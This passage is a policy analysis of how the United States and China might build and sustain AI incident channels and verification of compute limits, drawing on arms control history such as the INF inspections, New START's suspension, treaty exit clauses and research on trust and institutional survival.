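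Specialists have suggested ways to make a channel less vulnerable to wider disputes. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that American and Chinese dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. They want to model an AI dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. But China canceled the agreement's meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The agreement itself survived, so a regular forum may be easier to restart after a dispute than to shield from one.

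Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel for malfunctions, theft and misuse by criminals or other private groups. Other channels would deal with hostile acts that one government attributes to the other. This would keep accusations out of the voluntary channel, but in the first hours after an AI agent breaks into a power company, nobody may know whether it malfunctioned or followed orders. The United States is also interested in the cases the proposal leaves out. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

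### Can an agreement about chips ignore chip controls?

The negotiators could leave export controls out of the incident channel because it does not require anyone to count chips. Export controls would be much harder to leave out of an agreement that limits compute. China would be accepting a limit on something the United States is already trying to keep from it, and would ask why it should also open its data centers. A complete declaration of China's chips could also incriminate the companies that own them, because it would list any brought in against American rules. Inspectors checking the list would in effect be helping to enforce the export controls.

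One reply is that export controls did not prevent arms control agreements during the Cold War. The United States and its allies restricted exports of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, and the restrictions stayed in place through SALT I, the 1987 missile treaty and START. The comparison is limited because those treaties counted missiles that the Soviet Union built for itself, whereas many of China's best AI chips are American designs. The two cases will become more alike as Chinese companies make more of their own chips. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own supply, although he thought China was probably many years behind.

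The parties could also limit how the information is used instead of which subjects the agreement covers. An agreement might require both governments to count every chip, wherever it came from, and forbid them to use the declarations in export cases. American officials would then have to ignore evidence of smuggling that they already had, and Congress might not allow that.

Alternatively, Washington could offer to sell China more chips in return for inspections. That would give China a reason to keep admitting inspectors, but it would repeat the Iran deal's exchange of access for economic relief. Any new chip restriction, even one imposed over Taiwan or cyberattacks, would then give China a reason to shut inspectors out. The September approach of excluding export controls is therefore sound for talks and alerts, but inspections would need an explicit rule about what happens when the controls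 change.

### Who could break the separation

In the United States, the Treasury leads the AI talks, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules and can issue new ones in the week of a summit. Bessent has played down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, can pass stricter controls or press for arms sales to Taiwan. A new president can let the channel lapse, as happened to the Geneva dialogue.

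China has fewer visible decision-makers, but several ministries are involved there too. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the 2024 AI dialogue, supported by the science and industry ministries. A department responsible for all relations with the United States is more likely than a technical agency to use AI talks as a bargaining tool. The leadership can also overrule any ministry on Taiwan.

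For now, much depends on Trump and Xi themselves. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". According to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the September agreements on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the current stability more durable. Officials who meet regularly could keep a channel open through a change of president, but not if either leader ordered it closed.

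## Whether inspections build trust or need it first

Wang Zichen hopes that regular contacts can steady relations between Washington and Beijing. That hope depends on cooperation producing trust. The strategist Colin Gray believed instead that arms control succeeds only when relations are already good enough to make it unnecessary. If Gray was right, inspections of AI data centers would have to wait until the United States and China hardly needed them. Theorists of reassurance reply that a state can earn a suspicious rival's trust by taking steps that a hostile state would avoid.

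### Gray's paradox

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank in Virginia, restates Gray's argument that governments acquire weapons for political purposes. On this view, a government that wants to overturn the existing order will not give up the weapons it needs to do so. It either signs agreements that don't limit those weapons or signs and cheats. Once hostility fades, both sides want fewer weapons anyway, so arms control follows peace.

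Dodge also says that democracies tolerate cheating because leaders who have celebrated a treaty would rather play down violations than tell voters they may now be less safe. She proposes that a "red team" of skeptics advise every American negotiation, and that Congress make each administration say in advance how it would respond to violations. She thinks that without such changes, the United States would be better off with no arms control.

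Some of Dodge's evidence is weaker than it looks. She cites the growth in Soviet warheads after 1972, but SALT I limited missile launchers, not warheads, and the United States was adding warheads too. New START also fits the paradox poorly, because inspections continued at close to the full quota for six years after Russia annexed Crimea. A defender of Gray could answer that relations must still have been good enough, but if the only sign of good relations is that inspections continue, the paradox can explain any outcome.

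### Kydd's reassurance game

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) starts from uncertainty. Each of two states is either a security seeker, which prefers to return cooperation, or hostile, which prefers to exploit it. Each knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other state is a security seeker. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the game with these payoffs:

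| Outcome | Payoff to a security seeker | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Both states choose at the same time, see what the other did, revise their trust and choose again. The payoffs in the first round are multiplied by α, which is small if the first step is modest compared with what comes later.

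In the second round, a hostile state always defects. A security seeker with trust t expects a payoff of 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from defecting, so it cooperates only if t is at least one half. If trust starts lower than that, something in the first round has to raise it to at least one half before the security seeker will cooperate in the second.

Suppose that security seekers cooperate in the first round and hostile states defect, so that the opening move reveals each state's type. This works only if neither type gains by switching. A security seeker risks losing α to a hostile partner, but it can gain full cooperation later if the partner is also a security seeker. A hostile state could imitate it by holding back at first and exploiting its partner when the stakes are higher. With the payoffs above, the security seeker accepts the risk and the hostile state does not bother to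 imitate it when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

| Starting trust t | Smallest first step that reveals intentions | Largest first step a security seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |

A suitable first step exists at every level of trust above zero, so Kydd concludes that two security seekers can always reassure each other. But the range of suitable first steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. When trust is 5%, the first step must be worth between 10% and 11% of the later one, and no government can measure its stakes that precisely.

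Opening a few harmless sites falls below the lower limit and proves little, since a hostile state would open them too. If a state is asked to open everything at once, the demand exceeds the upper limit and would frighten it off even if it had nothing to hide. The game also assumes that each state can see what the other did in the first round. Armed rivals usually need satellites or inspectors for that, so they need some verification before they can use inspections to build trust.

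Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and told each player their own type and the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was a security seeker. They played for up to a dollar in the second round. The researchers chose conditions that favored cooperation, so that a failure would count heavily against the theory.

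As Kydd predicts, pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. At the lowest stakes, security seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative opening moves, so such a move revealed little. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85%, but few players risked making one. Low starting trust reduced cooperation much more than the theory allows. Kydd had written that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", but when trust started at one third, 60–80% of their pairs failed to do so, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but the results suggest that signals build trust and can still fail when distrust is deep.

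### Resident inspectors in Votkinsk and Utah

The 1987 missile treaty was a practical test of the two positions. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near one at Magna, Utah. They checked the vehicles leaving the plants for banned missiles. The United States built apartments with a swimming pool and a tennis court for the Soviet team for $1.6 million, according to an official American history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

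Many of those involved believed the inspections built trust. At a party at Votkinsk in June 1989, the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, said that "conscientious fulfillment of one treaty breeds trust", according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. The Moscow Times (2012) reports lasting friendships between officers on the two sides, and even marriages.

The daily routine relied much less on goodwill. An American nurse at Votkinsk wrote in 1992 that the inspectors lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave and went out only with escorts. In the first year, American teams carried out 245 inspection missions under the treaty and Soviet teams 97, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). American officials admitted that they had been so eager to catch cheating that they sometimes used technological "overkill", and the complicated instruments caused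 delays.

The worst dispute was over CargoScan, the X-ray scanner at the Votkinsk plant's exit. The two governments had signed detailed rules for it in December 1989. In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about storing the magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On March 1 they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar with a missile inside. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building under constant American watch while their governments discussed the problem.

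On the evening of March 9, the Soviets moved the railcar out. The American commander photographed it and used a treaty right to have the missile canister opened. Two more missiles left that day after manual inspection but without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do. The scanner was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history.

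Friendship may have helped, but the treaty also gave the American commander other ways to check the missiles while the scanner was out of use. Both governments also wanted the treaty to work, which favors Gray, because relations had improved greatly by 1990 and the Berlin Wall had fallen the previous November. But they had signed the treaty almost two years before the Wall fell, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Kydd treats Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in these years as signals of reassurance. The history fits his theory, but it cannot show how much the inspections contributed, because so much else was changing.

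Russian inspectors left Utah in 2001, when the treaty's 13 years of inspections ended. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 over a Russian missile that it considered banned. Whatever trust the inspectors built did not prevent the withdrawal, nor did it bring New START inspections back in 2022. Officers from rival countries can learn to respect each other over many years at a missile plant, but political leaders decide whether inspections go ahead.

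### Seismologists before the test ban

The Group of Scientific Experts worked on verification for two decades without a treaty to verify. The disarmament conference in Geneva created it in 1976, on Sweden's initiative, to study how countries could detect underground nuclear tests by sharing data from seismometers, which record earthquakes. Scientists from both Cold War blocs took part. They kept working after American, British and Soviet talks on a test ban broke off in 1980, and they held international trials of data exchange in 1984, in 1991 and starting in 1995.

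None of this required anyone to believe a rival's intentions were peaceful. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that stations in many countries can record, so the experts could compare one country's data with another's. They also avoided the hardest question, whether any government would stop testing.

American and Soviet teams went further in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, the countries ratified a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as an example of technical cooperation that helped arms control.

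Gray's argument explains the timing of the full test ban well. Governments began negotiating only in 1994, after the Cold War, despite nearly 20 years of seismology. But much of the monitoring system was ready by then, and they finished the treaty in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force, but its monitoring stations operate anyway. When Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, it said the stations on its territory would continue to send data.

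### American inspections of Chinese audit firms

The United States and China have tried inspections in accounting without much trust. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors in the United States, must also inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed there. China refused to allow these inspections for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two years.

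On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The two sides described it differently. The PCAOB said it could choose firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete audit papers and interview anyone involved. The Chinese regulator said the Americans would obtain the papers through the Chinese side, which would also take part in the interviews. Inspectors could view some sensitive details but not keep copies, a form of managed access.

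More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access and canceled its earlier finding that China was blocking it. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. That November it imposed penalties totaling $7.9 million, mostly on PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

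The PCAOB can find at any time that China is obstructing it again, which would restart the countdown to a trading ban. It had not done so by the end of 2024, which is evidence that it had access for two years. That is short compared with the nine years that New START inspections worked.

China admitted these inspectors to avoid a penalty, and the United States did not have to trust China's intentions. The threat was credible because a law had already set the penalty and the deadline, and China could avoid the penalty by complying. Audit files were also less sensitive than a missile base. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. This may have made the agreement easier by taking some of the most sensitive audits out of the PCAOB's reach. The case shows that pressure can open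 commercial files to a rival, but it is weak evidence that pressure would also open military secrets.

### Trust in intentions and trust in the instrument

A government can distrust its rival's intentions and still believe what a scanner shows. The Soviet questions about CargoScan were about the instrument, and technicians could answer them in five days, but no expert could have settled in that time whether Soviet intentions were peaceful. Gray's paradox and Kydd's game are both mainly about intentions, whereas many proposals for AI are designed to avoid relying on them.

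Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong wants tamper-evident records of which model a developer ran and what it did, along with cryptographic proofs that keep the model secret. In the basic version described by Lawfare, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm the result without seeing the data.

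Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only the computers connected to it, so it would not reveal an undeclared data center. A reliable instrument also does not guarantee access. In 2022, Russia objected to the terms of travel, not to how inspectors counted warheads, and Iran removed working cameras. Confidence in the instrument can help states that distrust each other start inspections, but they still need a reason to continue them.

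Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He hopes instead that technical talks will give each side confidence in the other's understanding of the risks. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a dangerous capability, American experts can ask how and tell from the answers whether anyone has thought seriously about it. Each country would then improve safety for its own reasons, with binding agreements as a possible bonus. This requires much less of the two governments than inspections would, but it also provides less, because a government may understand a risk and still decide to take it.

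### Developing the tools together

Neither side is likely to trust an instrument that its rival designed alone, which is a reason to do joint research before there is any agreement. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation on AI safety could make models generally more capable, help a rival catch up or expose sensitive information. A partner could also hide a backdoor in equipment that the two sides build together. After comparing four areas of research, Bucknall and colleagues find verification mechanisms and shared protocols particularly suitable for cooperation.

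They also describe a case in which the side that was ahead had an interest in sharing a safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. AI verification tools may be harder to share this way, because they have to work on the chips and models each side wants to protect.

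Chinese and Western researchers have already written about the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) was published on November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit. It examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check, and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing, and discussions with governments and companies. Two of its 12 authors, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the 2025 paper, so the two papers' support for joint research is not fully independent.

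It is less clear who would do the testing. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommend bringing more scientists into unofficial dialogues, some of which officials also attend. They write for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and suggest that its Cooperative Monitoring Center help run such meetings. Sandia has an interest in that role, and a weapons laboratory may not seem neutral to Chinese scientists. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would instead use the official US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. That would give the work more authority, but either government could stop it by canceling a meeting.

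*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out an important part of the problem, which is how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Camp and Bachman propose that the United States work with Britain and Japan if relations with China become too bad for joint work. Those allies could help develop and test the instruments, but Chinese engineers would still have to examine the instruments before China had any reason to trust the results.

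## Treaty clauses and institutions meant to keep verification going

A government can switch off a monitoring instrument even if it trusts it. Treaty drafters try to prevent this with clauses on withdrawal, suspension, consultation and renewal, and sometimes by creating an organization with its own staff. Some clauses slow a break by making a government wait or give something up before access ends, while others only put the break on record by requiring the government to state its reasons.

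### Leaving for "supreme interests"

Rodgers and Williams (2023), in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, find the same exit clause in most arms control treaties, from the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 to New START. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests, so the government that wants to leave judges for itself whether the condition is met. New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) also required that government to name the events in its withdrawal notice.

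Governments have read the withdrawal clause broadly. In December 2001 the United States announced that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses. It cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other countries and groups, and did not accuse Russia of a violation. When New START was signed, Russia declared that a threatening build-up of American missile defenses would count as an extraordinary event. The clause therefore mostly records a decision a government has already made, and only the notice period can delay withdrawal.

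| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Reasons required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF), 1987 | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes | United States left in 2019 |
| Conventional forces (CFE), 1990 | Unlimited | 150 days | Yes | Russia left in 2023 |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Yes | Expired in 2009 |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Unlimited | 6 months | No | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
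| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days | Yes | No member has left |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | To the end of 2012 | 3 months | No | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, one extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Yes | Expired in 2026 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the easiest of these treaties to leave, but no state has left it. All seven notice periods are shorter than the 12-month minimum that international law sets for treaties that permit withdrawal but have no exit clause.

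Notice periods have rarely changed a government's mind. The main exception is North Korea, which gave three months' notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it halted the process one day before its exit was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

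Neither party to New START used the exit clause. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, did not think that Russia's suspension jeopardized America's supreme interests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) called their view "curious", because in 2010 the Obama administration had described a much shorter loss of inspections as dangerous. The treaty's notice period applied only to withdrawal, so Russia could suspend at once and had little reason to withdraw. According to *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie, 2024), suspension also gave Moscow leverage, since Russia could offer to return in exchange for American concessions on Ukraine.

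### Suspension under the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the general rules for treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under the convention, a party may suspend a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty or the convention. New START has no suspension clause, and the United States did not consent to a suspension, so Russia relied on two of the convention's grounds.

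The first was material breach, which means repudiating a treaty without justification or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend all or part of the treaty. Russia cited the American weapon conversions and the travel restrictions on its inspectors, and the State Department rejected each complaint.

The second ground, a fundamental change of circumstances, applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to carry out. Russia argued that the United States was now seeking its "strategic defeat". Gottemoeller and Brown replied that aid to Ukraine affected neither the basis of New START nor the extent of the obligations under it. Russia had no more inspections to accept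 than before. A government also cannot invoke a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to the other party. The American aid resulted from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which breached the United Nations Charter, and Russia owes compliance with the Charter to every member, including the United States.

Russia's procedure was weak too. The convention normally gives the other side at least three months to object before a suspension starts, but Russia stopped sending most notifications on the day of its formal notice. A party may also lose the right to use either ground if it expressly agrees, knowing the facts, that the treaty continues in operation. On February 8, 2023, less than two weeks before Putin announced the suspension, the Russian Foreign Ministry reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to New START, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with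 New START Treaty*.

The United States had the better legal case but no way to enforce it. The convention requires parties that disagree about a suspension to seek a peaceful solution. After 12 months, either can turn to a conciliation commission, whose report does not bind them. Calling the suspension invalid did let the United States treat New START as still in operation and present its own refusals as temporary, so Russia could have returned without a new treaty or another Senate vote.

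Russia had already suspended the CFE treaty in 2007 and an agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium in 2016, and it resumed neither, although suspension is in theory easier to reverse than withdrawal. Drafters could try to regulate suspension in the treaty itself instead of leaving it to general international law, for example by limiting it to 90 days and requiring data exchanges to continue. Neither New START nor the CFE treaty had such a rule, so they provide no evidence of whether states would follow one.

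### Consultation, exemptions and satellites

A duty to consult works only if both sides attend the meetings. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, judge that the INF Treaty's commission was ultimately ineffective against non-compliance. Russia stayed away from New START's commission, where the parties were supposed to discuss each year how much missile flight data to exchange, so without a session they could not agree on an amount. A rule that repeats the last agreed amount might have helped, although a similar rule did not save the 2018 Open Skies flights.

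Reporting duties can also weaken when nobody checks the reports. In 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information on their defense research and disease outbreaks. Rodgers and Williams note that only 35 countries did so in 2003. Participation was highest in 2022, when 98 of 185 members took part.

Exemption clauses can make inspections break down faster, because they let a host close its sites to inspectors without leaving or suspending the treaty. Russia used New START's clause to close all its inspectable sites at once. A safer clause would list the acceptable reasons for an exemption, cover only a few sites at a time and expire after a fixed period. The host could still refuse entry outside those limits, but it would have to break the treaty openly.

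The ban on interfering with satellites held up best. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count ten such bans in their data on treaties from 1959 to 2015, along with seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. New START had both kinds of ban, although it allowed the usual covers and shelters at missile bases. Parsie lists five provisions that the State Department found Russia had violated by the end of 2023, and none concerned satellites. It is hard to tell how much the ban helped prevent interference, because attacking a nuclear rival's satellites is dangerous with or without a treaty. The ban also did little to help verify warhead counts, which depended on inspectors.

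### End dates

A treaty with an end date can lapse without any government having to justify leaving. Albertson (2025), in *Life After New START: Navigating a New Period of Nuclear Arms Control*, explains that the drafters of New START allowed only one extension because they expected a later agreement to replace it. START I had been replaced this way, though after a gap. It expired in December 2009, and New START entered into force 14 months later. During the gap, the Obama administration argued that inspections had to resume promptly. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The deadline helped then because both governments already wanted a successor, but no successor to New START was ready in 2026.

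Inspections can also be set to end before the limits they check. The INF Treaty banned its missiles indefinitely, but its inspections ended in 2001. By 2008 Russia was testing missiles that the United States considered banned. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors might have missed these missiles because they were allowed to visit only specified sites.

The Moscow Treaty had a related weakness. Under the text published by Outlook India, START I remained in force, but the new treaty set up no inspections of its own. When START I expired, three years before the deadline for the Moscow Treaty's limits, the inspections that had provided information about the two arsenals ended.

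### Keeping verification after the limits expire

One proposal for New START was to let the limits expire but continue the inspections and notifications. Albertson considers this unworkable. Moscow would argue that its secrecy laws forbid sending classified data without a binding agreement, and the United States would not willingly host Russian military inspectors without a treaty. The two sides would also have to renegotiate who pays for visits and what legal protection inspectors have.

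These objections are strong for inspections but weaker for simple notices. Russia and the United States still notify each other of missile launches under their separate 1988 agreement. Fella and colleagues report that the centers that exchange these messages still operate.

The proposal also gives each side less in return for opening its bases. Once the limits are gone, inspections still expose secrets, but the other side no longer has to limit its forces in exchange. Each side still learns more about the other's forces, which may be worth a data exchange but not a visit to a missile base.

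Albertson does accept a version of the idea. If only one of Russia and China will negotiate, he would have the United States discuss an information-sharing agreement without numerical limits. The best time to negotiate one would be while an existing treaty still has years to run. The parties could give the new agreement its own duration and legal protection for inspectors, so that inspections would not end automatically when the existing treaty's limits expired, though either side could still stop them.

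### Automatic triggers

Some clauses, such as automatic penalties, are meant to work even when governments hesitate to act. The threat of an automatic penalty can slow a breakdown in inspections, but once the penalty takes effect, the other side has less reason to cooperate unless cooperating ends it. China admitted American audit inspectors in time to avoid a trading ban, whereas Iran still kept inspectors out after snapback restored UN sanctions. Snapback also had an expiry date, which gave the European governments a reason to use it before they lost it.

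Inspections can also have automatic triggers, such as the one Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for unusual computing activity. But the host would still have to let inspectors in, and it would soon lose patience if harmless activity kept triggering inspections.

### Staff numbers and survival

The best statistical evidence on institutional design comes from research on international organizations. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, followed 150 of them from 1815 to 2014. By the end of that period, 89 still existed, 36 had ended, 16 had been replaced and nine had become part of another organization. The study's survival analysis estimates how each characteristic of an organization changes its risk of ending in a given year.

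Only the size of the secretariat clearly predicted whether an organization died. The results imply that organizations with more than 50 staff had a 77–90% lower risk of dying in a given year than smaller ones, after controlling for other characteristics. Only four large organizations in the sample died, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization. Withdrawal and amendment clauses, the precision of the mandate, and war between members made no significant difference. Organizations that used majority voting were at greater risk in their first years, but after roughly a decade they became increasingly likely to outlast those that needed consensus.

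Large staffs may help an organization survive because officials find compromises, look for new tasks and raise money when a member stops paying. But governments also give more staff to the organizations they value most, and Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to separate the two explanations. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 organizations, and most of the missing numbers were for organizations that had ended. They counted an organization as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizable bureaucracy, which could exaggerate the effect of staff size on survival.

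The study also provides little evidence about agreements between two rivals, because it covers only organizations with at least three members and a secretariat, which excludes New START. It counts an organization as alive as long as its members meet at least once every ten years. The IAEA easily meets that standard, although its inspectors cannot enter Iran's enrichment plants. A large secretariat probably helps an inspectorate survive a quarrel among its members, but it cannot force a member to admit inspectors.

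### Strict verification and short lives

The agreements with the most intensive verification have not lasted. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on their verification rules. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access carry the most weight in the score, followed by whether inspections are automatic and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover. Inspectors' independence and rules on satellites carry less.

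| Agreement | Score | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran deal | 48.82 | UN sanctions restored in 2025 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 | In force without the United States and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
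| Seabed Treaty (nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 | In force |

Inspections do not necessarily shorten an agreement's life. Rivals demand the strictest verification for the weapons they fear most, which are also the weapons they are most likely to want back. Few governments want nuclear weapons on the seabed, so a ban on putting them there is easier to keep. START I, which had extensive inspections, ran its full 15 years and had a successor.

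The scores are rough. They came from the same two-day research sprint as the count of 128 agreements, and the weights are a matter of judgment. The Antarctic Treaty's score looks too low, since the treaty lets members' observers visit any station at any time. The scores also measure a treaty's rules rather than how they were carried out, so New START gets 56.84 even for the years when no inspections were possible.

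Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the same database to compare who does the inspecting across 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties' own inspectors carry out 95% of the mechanisms. In multilateral treaties, an international institution carries out 47.4%. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as national inspectors.

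Remote monitoring equipment could help a regime survive a crisis, because it can keep sending data when inspectors can't get visas or flights. But some of it depends on the host's cooperation. Iran kept the recordings from IAEA cameras and later took cameras down. A seismic station outside a country, by contrast, can detect an explosion there without its permission. This difference may partly reflect the different work of the IAEA and the test ban organization, which has 337 monitoring facilities.

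### The irreversibility paradox

States want arms agreements to last, but they also want a way out if circumstances change. Rodgers and Williams call this the irreversibility paradox. An exit clause can make an agreement easier to reach and later easier to end. In 1987 Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged President Reagan to insist on such a clause in the INF Treaty. Nunn feared that the United States might one day need nuclear missiles in Europe again because of the Soviet advantage in tanks. The clause helped the treaty gain political support in the United States, which used it to withdraw in 2019.

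Rodgers and Williams offer only weak support, from six cases, for their conclusion that flexible agreements last longer. They judged that only the Biological Weapons Convention was still in force and working relatively successfully, and it has no inspections. The most flexible case, a set of voluntary American and Soviet pledges made in 1991 to cut short-range nuclear weapons, did not keep Russia from expanding its arsenal in the 2000s. The INF Treaty had no end date and lasted 31 years, about twice as long as New START. Debre and Dijkstra also found no benefit from flexibility in a much larger sample.

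Exit clauses may still matter, because some agreements might never have been signed without them. Neither study can measure this effect, since unsigned agreements do not appear in the data. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Rodgers and Williams that limits on plutonium lasted because neither side needed to make more of it. Many governments and companies want more AI chips, so parties to an agreement limiting them would have a much stronger incentive to use its exit clauses.

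## Ratified treaties and executive agreements

An exit clause sets out how a state may leave an agreement, but domestic law determines who can decide to leave. Scholars disagree about whether US agreements last longer when the Senate has approved them.

### Four forms of American commitment

In American law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved New START, Open Skies and the CFE treaty this way. An executive agreement is an international commitment that a president makes without that vote. In one version, the congressional-executive agreement, both houses of Congress approve it by simple majority. They can vote on a finished text, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, but far more often they authorize the president in advance to make agreements of a certain kind. In the other, the president relies only on the powers of the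 office, such as those of commander-in-chief. International law treats all of these as equally binding.

The fourth form is a political commitment without legal force, such as a joint statement. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) studies more than 3,000 such commitments and argues that they increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. The US-China channel for AI incidents appears to be such a commitment.

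### How China approves and leaves agreements

China's 1990 law on treaty procedure also distinguishes several levels of agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, including political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many lesser agreements, and a single ministry can sign one within its own field. Since 2023, officials have also had to report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022).

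China must follow the same procedure to amend or leave an agreement as it used to make it. This gives the legislature a formal say in withdrawal, which the US Constitution does not clearly give the Senate. But the legislature's Standing Committee is unlikely to resist a decision by the party leadership, so the rule offers a foreign partner little extra security.

### Nyarko's survival analysis

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tested whether the form of an American agreement predicts how long it lasts. He used all 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list. Only 5% were treaties. He counted an agreement as ended once the department dropped it from the list, whatever the reason. By this measure, 20% ended during the study period, after an average of 7.3 years.

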